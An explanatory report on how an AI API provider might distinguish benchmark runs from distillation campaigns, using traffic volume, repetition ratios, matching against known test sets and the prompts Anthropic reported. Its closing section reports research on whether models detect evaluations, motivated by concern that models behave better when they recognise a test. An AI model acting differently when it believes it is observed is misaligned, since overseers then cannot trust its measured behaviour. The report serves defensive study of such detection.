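# Telling Benchmark Evaluation Apart from Distillation in AI API Traffic

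## Why a benchmark run and data harvesting can look the same

Most software that uses a large language model reaches it through an API, a connection over which a customer's program sends written requests and receives answers. The company that sells this access to its model is the provider. Some customers send long lists of questions and keep every answer, either to measure how well the model performs or to collect data for training another model.

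One reason to send questions to a model is to measure its performance. A benchmark run sends a fixed set of test questions and scores the answers. Researchers, testing organisations, customers and rival labs all make such runs, and this report calls them all evaluators. The other reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Harvesting, by contrast, means collecting answers from someone else's model through its API, without the provider's permission, to use as training data. A campaign is harvesting that one party spreads over several accounts.

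How a provider could tell the two activities apart became a public question in late February 2026. On the 23rd, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) from its Claude models. Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and argued that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts revealed their purpose. It also conceded that a prompt of the kind it had seen might look harmless on its own. This evidence all comes from the provider's side of the connection, whereas training happens on the customer's side. The closest Anthropic came to evidence of training was matching the timing of MiniMax's traffic against that company's public product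 roadmap. None of the three labs had responded when Latent Space's newsletter item *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax* reported the accusation and the wide criticism it drew.

Three days after the announcement, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, asked on a live podcast how a provider would know that somebody was distilling and not just evaluating. He was talking to Nathan Lambert, author of the newsletter Interconnects, and swyx, the writer behind Latent Space, on Latent Space's *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat (SWE-Bench Dead)* (2026). Raschka was collecting a model's answers for a chapter of his book at the time, and he said he used "basically almost the same script" for evaluating models.

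### What reaches the provider

An API request has few parts. *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, lists them as the messages in the conversation so far, the model's name, and some optional settings. The provider can add details from its own records, such as which account's key was used, when the request arrived, which network address it came from, and who pays the bill. It also has the model's answer.

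After the provider returns an answer, the customer may show it to a person, grade it, delete it or keep it for years without sending the provider any further message about it. As Raschka put it, people distil "somewhere later", not while they are on the platform.

Request settings reveal slightly less about a caller's purpose than they used to. Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, so an evaluator who wants repeatable scores has a reason to set it to zero. But recent Claude models return an error for any temperature below 1, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for customers whose software was written for OpenAI's API. Evaluators and harvesters therefore send the same value or leave the field out.

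The same guide limits each request to one answer, so anyone who wants five answers to a question has to send it five times. Evaluators use this repeated sampling because a model's answers vary between attempts; swyx mentioned benchmarks that people run three to five times. Harvesters can also use it, because several attempts at a problem are more likely to produce an answer worth training on. In the provider's records, both appear as the same question sent repeatedly.

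### Why text is enough

There is one setting that could have separated the two activities, had distillation kept its original meaning. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described training a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, computes. Raschka, in *Distilling reasoning models for efficient reasoning*, a chapter of his book *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, calls this soft distillation. Hard distillation uses only the text that the teacher wrote. Training means adjusting the student so as to shrink a quantity called the loss, and the two methods have different ones:

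```
hard:  loss = − Σ_t  log S(y_t)
soft:  loss =   Σ_t  Σ_v  T_t(v) · log( T_t(v) / S_t(v) )
```

Here y_t is the token the teacher generated at step t, and S(y_t) is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the question and the answer up to that point. In the second line, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and T_t(v) and S_t(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to token v at step t. The hard loss falls as the student becomes more likely to generate the teacher's tokens. The soft loss falls as the student's probabilities for all tokens, including those the teacher did not generate, get closer to the teacher's.

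Soft distillation needs far more data per answer than hard distillation. The answers Raschka collected from DeepSeek's R1 model averaged 1,524 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, soft distillation would need about 152 million probabilities for an answer of that length, while hard distillation would need only the 1,524 tokens. Soft distillation also usually requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens the same way, so it works best within one family of models.

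Outsiders mostly cannot get the probabilities anyway. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for them and always returns that field empty. For OpenAI's reasoning models, a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message saying that the option is not supported. Providers that do return probabilities return only a few. For Google's models, the documentation for the LangChain software library gives a range of 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, concludes that distillation in the technical sense is not possible through an API at all, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

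Hard distillation works well enough to concern providers. DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the text by ordinary fine-tuning. TheSequence (2026) reports that the larger students became strong at competition mathematics. DeepSeek used only the text even though it owned the teacher and had access to its probabilities.

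Because plain text is enough to copy a model, a harvester needs nothing that an ordinary customer does not also receive. If copying required full probabilities, harvesters would have to request them, and a provider could use those requests to tell them apart from most customers.

### One loop and two uses for the file

The program that does the collecting is short. Stripped to its bones it looks like this:

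```
questions = load(question_file)
for q in questions:
    answer = call_api(model, q.text, settings)
    save(q.text, q.correct_answer, answer)
```

The provider takes part in one line, the third. The correct answer sits in the customer's own file, and the script has no reason to send it. Everything that separates a benchmark run from distillation comes afterwards, in a second program that never contacts the provider:

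```
to score:  for each saved row, compare answer with correct_answer;
           report the share that match

to train:  for each saved row, adjust the student so that it becomes
           more likely to write answer when given q.text
```

Raschka's published code follows this pattern closely. His book covers evaluation in chapter 3 and distillation in chapter 8, according to his *Book companion hub*. *Chapter 8 Bonus Material*, in the book's code repository, describes a script that reads a file of maths problems, sends them to a model and writes a row for each with the problem, the correct answer, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The scoring program from chapter 3 runs on the resulting file once the user specifies which columns to read.

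His chapter 8 file holds R1's answers to 12,000 problems from the MATH collection. Before training on the answers, he scored them and found that 10,871 (90.6%) were right. So the same 12,000 exchanges produced a benchmark score and then a training set.

On the podcast, Raschka mentioned two sets of maths problems, one of 500 and one of 12,000, and spoke of both as his benchmarks. In the book, the 500 are a well-known test called MATH-500, and the 12,000 are the rest of the collection, which is used for training. A provider cannot tell evaluation from distillation just by checking which set a customer is working through, because the repository also gives a command for collecting distillation data on the 500 test problems. Training on test questions is bad practice if a lab means to use the test afterwards, but a careless lab could still do it.

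In answer to Raschka's question, Lambert thought the main sign was quantity, along with patterns across similar accounts. Swyx agreed that a distillation campaign is "actually pretty hard to distinguish" from an internal benchmark, since both produce a high volume of near-identical requests, but thought that anyone sending tens or hundreds of thousands is obviously distilling. The lower end of that range looks too low, because sending Raschka's larger set five times takes 60,000 requests, and a big company tests its models on many sets.

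Raschka pointed out that large-scale evaluations and customer-service chatbots also produce enormous numbers of answers for ordinary reasons. He guessed that a provider would look at the range of topics, which would be broad for distillation and narrow for a maths benchmark. It bothered him that, to recognise benchmark questions or measure the range of topics, the provider has to examine its customers' queries, which many customers would consider private.

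Because a benchmark run and data harvesting can use the same script, a provider cannot determine the purpose of a single exchange, or of a single run of modest size, from its content. This argument is much weaker for millions of exchanges from thousands of coordinated accounts, because few evaluators have any reason to behave like that. Raschka's point implies that no field in a request shows whether it is for evaluation or distillation, but it leaves open how much a provider can learn from traffic in bulk.

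### Purpose, permission and identity

People discussing suspicious traffic tend to conflate three questions: what the answers are for, whether the provider's terms allow that use, and who is behind the account. They can easily answer one and believe they have answered all three.

A rival lab might send a maths test to Claude only to publish Claude's score beside that of its own new model. This is evaluation, but the lab's identity makes the traffic look highly suspicious. Whether the run is permitted may also depend on facts unrelated to training. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that ran the test through a reseller would break the access rules even if it did no distillation. American rivals can lose access too. Swyx said on the podcast that Anthropic had earlier blocked both OpenAI and xAI from using its models,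 though he was unsure whether an accusation of distillation was part of the xAI case.

A student who trains a small model on a large model's answers is distilling, but whether the student is also harvesting depends on which large model it is. Raschka's chapter teaches this project with R1 as the teacher, for roughly $50 in API fees, and warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms may restrict the same use of their models' text. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, has a setting that limits a request to models whose licences permit training on the output. Changing one model name can therefore turn permitted use into forbidden use, even if the code and questions are otherwise the same. It can also be unclear whether restrictive terms apply to a homework project, since they are typically aimed at competing models. Lambert calls the wording vague and writes that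 nobody has taken action against the smaller model builders who once worried about it.

The hardest case is a company that runs a benchmark, stores the answers as any careful evaluator would, and decides a year later to train on them. A provider that classified the traffic as evaluation was correct, because that was its purpose when the company sent it. The case does not fit the definition of harvesting well, since the company did not collect the answers for use as training data. If the terms forbid the training, the breach happens a year after the last request, on a machine the provider has never seen. A better detector would not help, because the company had not yet decided to train on the answers when it sent the requests.

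A customer comparing models before buying can also look like a data harvester, though the purpose is legitimate and the use is permitted. Anthropic encourages such testing in its compatibility guide, which explains how to send an existing program's requests to Claude by changing the address, the key and the model name. A company that does this may open a new account, send a long list of prompts in an afternoon, and then stop while it considers the price.

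In this last case, the provider has trouble identifying the customer. A new account has no history, and many people compare models through a relay, a reseller that forwards many customers' requests through accounts it controls, so the provider sees the relay instead of the customer. OpenRouter works roughly this way, and Raschka likes it because he often compares models. Relays can also hide harvesters. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

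Anthropic's evidence addresses three separate questions. IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata bear on identity. The fraudulent accounts and the regional restrictions bear on permission, and if the facts are as Anthropic states them, the labs broke its rules whatever they did with the answers. Only the volume, structure and focus of the prompts bear directly on purpose, which is what Raschka was asking about. Someone could fully accept the evidence on identity and permission and still want to know more about purpose.

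### What each mistake costs

A provider that blocks an evaluator by mistake interrupts work that other people rely on. If a benchmark run stops at question 300 of 500, nobody can fairly compare its score with one from a complete run. If the evaluator is a prospective customer, the provider has probably lost a sale. If it is an independent tester, the public loses an outside check on the model and is left with the provider's own figures.

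A blocked evaluator would also struggle to appeal. It can use its scores to show that it graded the answers, but not that it did nothing else with them. Raschka, for example, graded his file and then trained on it. This problem is probably worst for evaluators with little standing. Anthropic responded to the campaigns it alleged by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudulent accounts used these routes most often, but honest students, researchers and small companies use them too.

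Failing to detect a distillation campaign causes a different kind of harm. Anthropic says that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, that the resulting models probably lack the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development, and that it undermines American export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest in all three claims, both commercially and as a supporter of those controls.

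Lambert's estimate in Interconnects is more modest and depends on the amount of traffic. He thought the traffic attributed to DeepSeek was too small to make a real difference to its next model, but that the combined traffic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax was large enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. He added that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand, so even a large amount of data may not help. On that view, failing to detect one student does a provider almost no harm, though failing to detect a campaign of millions of exchanges may do considerable harm.

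The two mistakes also differ in how far a provider can undo them. Text already delivered cannot be recalled, whereas a wrongly blocked account can be restored in a day, though a missed deadline or a public accusation is harder to undo. This gives the provider some reason to act early on weak evidence. That reason is stronger because an undetected distillation campaign hurts the provider itself, while much of the harm from a wrongful block falls on the evaluator and whoever was waiting for the results.

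## How much traffic each activity produces

Lambert and swyx both treated request volume as the main sign of distillation, and it is also the easiest thing for a provider to measure. Whether it works as a test depends on how many requests honest evaluators send and how many answers someone distilling a model needs, and both numbers vary widely, with overlapping ranges.

### Counting a benchmark run

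Four numbers determine the size of a benchmark run:

```
requests = questions × repeats × model settings × calls per question
```

Repeats are the attempts at each question. Model settings are the variants under test, such as one model told to think briefly and then at length. An ordinary question takes one call. An agent (a model that works through a task in steps by running commands and reading the results) normally makes one call per step.

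| Run (illustrative) | Questions | Repeats | Settings | Calls per question | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | 30 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1,920 |
| Standard maths test | 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Raschka's larger maths set | 12,000 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Coding tasks for an agent | 500 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

The coding run has as many questions and repeats as the standard maths test, but it takes 50 times as many requests.

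Evaluators have good reason to repeat their runs, because scores vary from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as much as many of the improvements that labs announce. They recommend several runs per task, especially for measuring small gains. An evaluator who does this sends several times as much traffic as one who runs each task once.

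### What evaluators actually send

The assumed 50 calls per coding task is a little low. According to nilenso's *Reference Tables*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 56,548 steps to attempt the 730 coding tasks of SWE-bench Pro once, an average of 77.5 per task. GPT-5 took 43,404 steps. Three passes with Sonnet 4.5 would take about 170,000 requests, more than all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

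The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, is a broader suite of nine tests that mixes short questions with agent tasks. The questions and repeats listed in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* add up to about 6,400 attempts for each model setting. Roughly 4,850 are questions that the model answers directly, and the other 1,552 are agent tasks with limits of between 50 and 1,000 turns. If the average agent task took 50 turns, the full run would need about 82,000 requests. If every agent task went to its limit, the run would need 590,000, though agents that average 60 to 80 steps would rarely get near a limit of 500.

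All of that is for one effort setting, which controls how hard the model works on a task, and new models come with several. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its settings on an earlier version of the Index. The lowest used 13.1 million output tokens and the highest 143.7 million. Multiplying one run by five gives only a rough total, because agents take more turns at higher effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model took around six times as many turns at its maximum setting as at its lowest on a set of office tasks.

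Grading adds traffic that the formula leaves out. Artificial Analysis often uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In its test of reading long documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checks each of 1,275 criteria in a separate call, and every model attempts the test five times. For each setting of any company's model, this test therefore sends OpenAI 6,375 grading requests, about as many as there are attempts in the whole Index. Failed calls add more traffic because Artificial Analysis's software retries them up to 30 times.

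Research projects can be larger still:

- Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. Each attempt contained many calls, but the work was spread over several providers.
- Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts, using 25.58 billion tokens. They ran two of their three models on their own machines and the third through the French company Mistral's API. If that third model made the study's average of 31 tool calls per attempt, Mistral received something like 600,000 requests.
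- Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, tested ways for language models to control simulated robots. They logged 671,571 model calls over 50 days, at a list price of $95,600, using mainly Gemini, Claude and GPT models. They do not give a split by provider, but with three companies involved, at least one probably received more than 220,000.

Cost distinguishes evaluators from harvesters no better than the number of requests does. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a selection of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800 in API fees, but running a leading model on a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost as much as $2,829. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task on that benchmark, at a cost of $1.29, so one pass over the 500 tasks costs about $645.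 The Decoder reported that a full run of the Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940. Raschka's $50 of training data came from a much cheaper model, so the prices are not directly comparable, but they show that a large bill is not evidence of harvesting.

### How much data a harvester needs

A useful training set can contain 1,000 examples or fewer. In early 2025 the s1 project fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model, and it matched o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on competition maths. The LIMO project got similarly strong results from about 800 examples. Both projects started with a model that already knew a lot of mathematics, so the examples mainly had to teach it to reason at length. These results are evidence that a small set of collected outputs can improve a narrow skill in a capable student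 model, but much weaker evidence that it can transfer a teacher model's abilities in general.

A harvester usually sends more requests than it keeps examples. For instance, s1 collected answers to about 59,000 questions before selecting 1,000 for training, so the provider received about 59 requests for each example in the training set. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which can take a lot of computation to produce a small amount of good training text.

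Other sets are much larger. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked solutions to train its small R1 models, and OpenThoughts3, an open collection of reasoning data from 2025, has 1.2 million examples. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, contained 20 billion tokens. Producing that many tokens would take about 13 million exchanges if the answers averaged 1,524 tokens, as in Raschka's maths data, or between 800,000 and 2 million if they averaged 10,000 to 25,000.

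The number of collected answers a lab needs for useful training therefore depends on what it wants to improve. A thousand may be enough to improve one skill, while a lab that wants to improve a general-purpose model across many kinds of work would probably want hundreds of thousands or more. In its own experiments, Anthropic found significant gains in areas such as coding and tool use from fewer exchanges than in the campaigns it has described, though it does not say how many fewer.

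### The alleged campaigns on the same scale

In February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, but did not say over what periods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger figures and the periods they covered. The largest was Alibaba's, at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

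| Lab | Exchanges (all "over") | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | not given | unknown |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | not given | unknown |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | not given | unknown |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 20,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 | 860,000 |
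| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July 2026 | 250,000 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million |

The daily averages for Moonshot and Alibaba are based on the assumption that the counts cover all 92 days from May to July. Alibaba's daily count peaked at nearly 3 million.

All of these totals come from Anthropic and depend on whether it attributed the traffic to the right lab. They also count exchanges rather than training examples. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. The totals can also miss some harvesting entirely. According to the same report, SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained partly on Claude conversations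 bought from data vendors, which would appear in Anthropic's records as other people's traffic.

Lambert estimated the February traffic in tokens to compare it with training sets. He left out DeepSeek and assumed that each response to Moonshot or MiniMax had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Their 16.4 million exchanges would then total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's set has 20 billion, and Lambert thought one ten times that size would be very reasonable.

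This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length, since Anthropic published no token counts. On the podcast, Lambert gave a looser and lower figure for millions of exchanges, "tens of billions or 100,000,000,000 tokens". Long responses are plausible for agents, which both campaigns targeted, but agent traffic is also easy to overcount. An agent typically resends the whole conversation with each request, so summing tokens across requests counts the same text many times.

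However, Lambert's conclusion holds even if the responses were much shorter. If they were as short as the answers in Raschka's maths data, the total would still be 25 billion tokens, a little more than Olmo 3's entire set, so it is reasonable to believe that Moonshot and MiniMax received enough text to matter.

### Where a volume threshold fails

swyx's rule about tens or hundreds of thousands of requests fails for agent benchmarks. A single pass of SWE-bench Pro takes tens of thousands of requests, three passes take hundreds of thousands, and Lai and colleagues made far more than that. The rule would have worked better when most benchmarks took one call per question, because even a 3,000-question test repeated three times takes only 9,000 requests.

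A threshold in the hundreds of thousands of requests would also miss small training sets. Someone who already knows which questions to ask could collect an s1-sized set in 1,000 requests, fewer than the contest run in the first table. Large campaigns can also start small. Anthropic describes one unnamed lab that sent just over 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would extract Claude's reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The threshold would have missed the trial run, when blocking the lab would have prevented the most harm.

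Raising the threshold to a million would clear every evaluator described here, but it would also clear Xiaomi's alleged campaign and DeepSeek's traffic from February. It would still flag many customers who are neither evaluating nor harvesting. Anthropic's September report describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played fictional people and produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic banned the operation for deceiving its users, but a legitimate chat service could easily send as many messages.

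The largest volumes are strong evidence against benchmarking. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges equal about 2,700 passes of SWE-bench Pro with Sonnet 4.5. Lai and colleagues paid around 14 cents per logged call, and at that price the exchanges would cost about $21 million. Anthropic says these networks often use stolen cards and API keys, so a harvester might not pay the full price, but no evaluator has an obvious reason to buy that much testing of one company's models. Such volume is still not evidence of distillation until the provider has also ruled out a busy application or a relay.

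### What 150,000 exchanges can show

DeepSeek's February figure is the hardest to interpret because it falls where the ranges for evaluation and distillation overlap. It is less than three passes of SWE-bench Pro, but 150 times the size of the s1 training set. Lambert's view that it was too little to matter seems right for a lab that already had a strong reasoning model and was training a general one, although the same number of well-chosen answers could noticeably improve a narrow skill.

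The accounts could have sent 150,000 different questions once each or 500 questions 300 times each, and the total does not show which. The first would be far more useful for training. It is also unclear how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to DeepSeek, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out a rate per account. The figure covers only what Anthropic found. Swyx suspected that MiniMax's total was so high partly because Anthropic was watching while that campaign was under way. Lambert wrote that it is hard to know how much more the labs used Claude or other American models.

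The missing time span would help tell evaluation from distillation. Spread over a week, 150,000 exchanges would average about 21,000 a day, and over three months about 1,600 a day. A burst of a day or two after the release of a new Claude model would fit a large evaluation well. Months of steady traffic would be harder to explain as a single benchmark run, though it could still be a series of them. The dates would also let outsiders compare the traffic with DeepSeek's own model releases.

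Traffic volume is more informative when the time span is known. The July figure for DeepSeek's accounts is 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days. At that average rate, the accounts would have matched the entire February total in a little over four hours. The size and duration of the July traffic are enough for an outsider who accepts the attribution to rule out ordinary benchmarking as the main explanation. For February, the outsider has to rely on Anthropic's other evidence, such as requests for graded answers and shared payment methods.

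### Total, rate and persistence

A provider can measure the amount of traffic in more than one way, and the measures are related:

```
total = accounts × requests per account per day × days
```

A harvester can collect a given total at a low daily rate by using more accounts or taking more days. Lambert pointed out on Latent Space's podcast that per-account rate limits slow harvesters down and make them spread out their requests. An evaluator has little reason to spread requests out, and often works in bursts. Kapoor and colleagues built software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so that an evaluation takes hours instead of weeks.

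As a result, a benchmark evaluation can produce more traffic per account than a distillation campaign. At Alibaba's alleged peak, nearly 3 million exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account in a day. Xiaomi's alleged campaign averaged about 13 per account per day, roughly what one person might send while working. A researcher who runs SWE-bench Pro from one account in a day sends more than 50,000. The campaign figures are averages, and some accounts may have been far busier than others, but an alarm for high rates per account would flag the researcher first.

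Traffic that persists for weeks is not a reliable sign of distillation, because evaluators often return after a benchmark run ends. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that the research group upgraded its test setup in February 2026 and then re-evaluated key models on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis tests new models whenever labs release them, which can mean several in one week. Lai and colleagues' traffic lasted 50 days, longer than the periods Anthropic gives for the Xiaomi, Zhipu or DeepSeek campaigns, although those campaigns may have continued outside those periods. Ordinary applications produce more persistent traffic than either evaluation or distillation, since customers use them every day.

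The most informative of these measures is the total over several weeks for everyone working together, because a harvester cannot lower it without collecting less data. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the provider must first work out which accounts belong together. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February announcement averaged about 690 exchanges each over all the activity it described, fewer than the 1,000 a student sends by running a 500-question test twice.

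## What the prompts reveal: repetition, known questions, topics and requested answers

A provider can read what each account sends before it has worked out which accounts belong together. Anthropic's February announcement lists three hallmarks of distillation: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. It also includes a sample prompt similar to ones Anthropic saw at scale. The prompt begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and requests insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Any firm that sells data analysis could have written it, but Anthropic considers it a sign of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

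Leaving aside the coordinated accounts, a large coding benchmark would also show all three hallmarks. It concentrates many requests in one area, wraps every task in the same instructions, and tests a skill that every lab wants to train. The hallmarks therefore separate harvesting from ordinary chat much better than from evaluation. Providers need finer measurements to tell harvesting from evaluation, and repetition is the easiest to start with.

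### Repetition

An account may send exactly the same prompt many times, or it may send one template many times with new content in it, such as a fixed instruction followed by a different maths problem. Anthropic's data-analyst prompt is a template. To separate the two, a provider can find the text that most of an account's prompts share, remove it, and count the different pieces of content that remain:

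```
distinct ratio = different pieces of content / total prompts
```

If an account sends 500 maths questions five times each, its ratio of distinct questions to total questions sent is 500 / 2,500, or 0.2. The ratio is 1 for an account that sends 2,500 different questions once each, even if the same instruction precedes every question.

Within a single batch, the ratio of distinct questions to total requests mostly reflects how many attempts the customer made at each question. Evaluators and harvesters both have reasons to make one attempt or many, so a low ratio is not a reliable sign of evaluation. New questions usually teach a student model more than old ones, but a harvester may still send 500 questions five times and keep the best answer to each. That gives a ratio of 0.2, the same as an evaluator who makes five attempts at each question. An evaluator who runs a 12,000-question set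 once has a ratio of 1, as does a harvester who collects one answer per question.

The ratio is more useful over longer periods because evaluators often reuse the same questions. Suppose an evaluator reruns a 500-question test every week, asking each question five times, to check whether the model has changed, while a harvester sends 500 new questions every week, also five times each.

| Traffic (illustrative) | Prompts, week 1 | Ratio, week 1 | Prompts, 10 weeks | Different questions, 10 weeks | Ratio, 10 weeks |
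|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 2,500 | 0.20 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.02 |
| Harvester | 2,500 | 0.20 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 0.20 |

An evaluator who repeats the same test every week and a harvester who sends new questions every week look identical in the first week, but after ten weeks the harvester has sent ten times as many distinct questions. This difference would disappear if the evaluator added a new benchmark every week, or if the harvester resent its old questions whenever a better model came out.

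The simple ratio of different texts to total requests is misleading for agents, because they resend the growing conversation with each call, which makes nearly every request new text even when the task is old. In the earlier example of 500 coding tasks, with five attempts per task and 50 calls per attempt, the opening call is the same for all five attempts at a task, which gives 500 different texts. The other 49 calls in each of the 2,500 attempts are probably all different, which adds 122,500. The ratio is then 123,000 / 125,000, or 0.98, and a provider might wrongly conclude that the customer never repeats a task. Counting only the opening message of each attempt brings the ratio back to 500 / 2,500, or 0.2.

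How repeats are spread across questions may be more informative than how many there are. An evaluator normally gives every question the same number of attempts, because retrying only the failures would inflate the score. A harvester who has the correct answers is free to retry only the failures. Raschka's first pass over 12,000 problems left 1,129 wrong answers, so a second pass to replace them would need only 1,129 requests, all for problems the model had just failed. A provider can look for this pattern wherever it can grade the answers itself, as with public maths sets. It should first remove requests that ended in an error, because evaluators' software resends those automatically.

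This pattern also has exceptions. Some evaluators measure whether a model succeeds within, say, five attempts, and can save money by stopping at the first success. A harvester who collects four answers to every prompt and sorts them later leaves no uneven pattern.

### Known questions

Raschka suggested on Latent Space's podcast that a provider might recognise a question from a benchmark and take it as a sign that the customer is not stealing answers. For public tests the matching is straightforward. The provider cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words and checks how many of them occur in the prompt:

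```
overlap = runs from the test question that occur in the prompt
          / all runs in the test question
```

A 40-word question has 33 runs of eight words. If a prompt contains the whole question, the overlap is 1 no matter how many instructions surround it, because the formula divides by the length of the question, not the prompt.

One match is weak evidence, since a student may paste in a single problem from a public test. The provider should also measure coverage, the share of the test's questions that the account has sent. Someone who sends 498 of the 500 questions in MATH-500, in the order of the published file, is almost certainly working through that file.

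A provider can also search prompts for the wording that standard evaluation software puts around each question. Evaluators often use such software, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and the wording is public. The provider can also search for marker strings, which are long random codes that some benchmark authors put in their files to help labs keep the test out of their training data. Marker strings will turn up rarely, because the marker is usually not part of the question and the evaluator's program does not need to send it. An agent that opens a benchmark's files while working might send one by accident.

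Matching prompts to known test sets shows which questions an account sent, but not why it sent them. Public test sets appeal to harvesters because the included answers make it easy to discard bad examples. A harvester could also run a well-known benchmark as cover while sending 50,000 other questions from the same account. A provider that finds all of MATH-500 in an account's traffic therefore still needs to examine the prompts that did not match.

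Matching also misses many honest evaluators. A company that tests models on its own customer-support tickets has no public file to match, and many test authors keep their questions secret. Rewriting a question can also defeat matching. Changing every eighth word of the 40-word question alters only five words, but it puts a changed word in each of the 33 runs, so the overlap drops to zero. Evaluators rewrite questions to check whether a model has memorised the originals, and harvesters rewrite them to get more training examples from the same source.

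Some collections contain both training and test questions. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing, written by the same people in the same style. You can look up which list a question is on. However, many evaluators put a few solved training problems at the top of each test prompt to show the model the expected format, so the presence of training questions is not a reliable sign of harvesting.

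The split between training and test problems in MATH has changed. Originally, 5,000 of the 12,500 problems were for testing. In 2023, OpenAI researchers kept only 500 of those for testing and moved the other 4,500 to the training set, which is why Raschka had 12,000 training problems. A provider that sees one of the 4,500 can correctly call it a test question or a training question, depending on which version of the dataset it consults. Methods that compare meaning instead of wording, which the next section covers, have even more difficulty because the training and test questions are so similar.

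### Asking a model whether it sees a test

A provider could avoid lists by having a language model read each conversation and judge whether it comes from an evaluation. Researchers have measured how well models can do this, though their concern is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen evaluation conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 conversations from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports their best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

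Li and colleagues ran a newer version of the experiment with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 of them from evaluations. They used 20 questions with two possible answers, including four from the earlier study. One was whether the output was more likely to serve an end user or to receive a score. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a small sample and scored each conversation by its share of "evaluation" answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.89. The newest model in each company's family beat the older ones, so today's models would probably do better.

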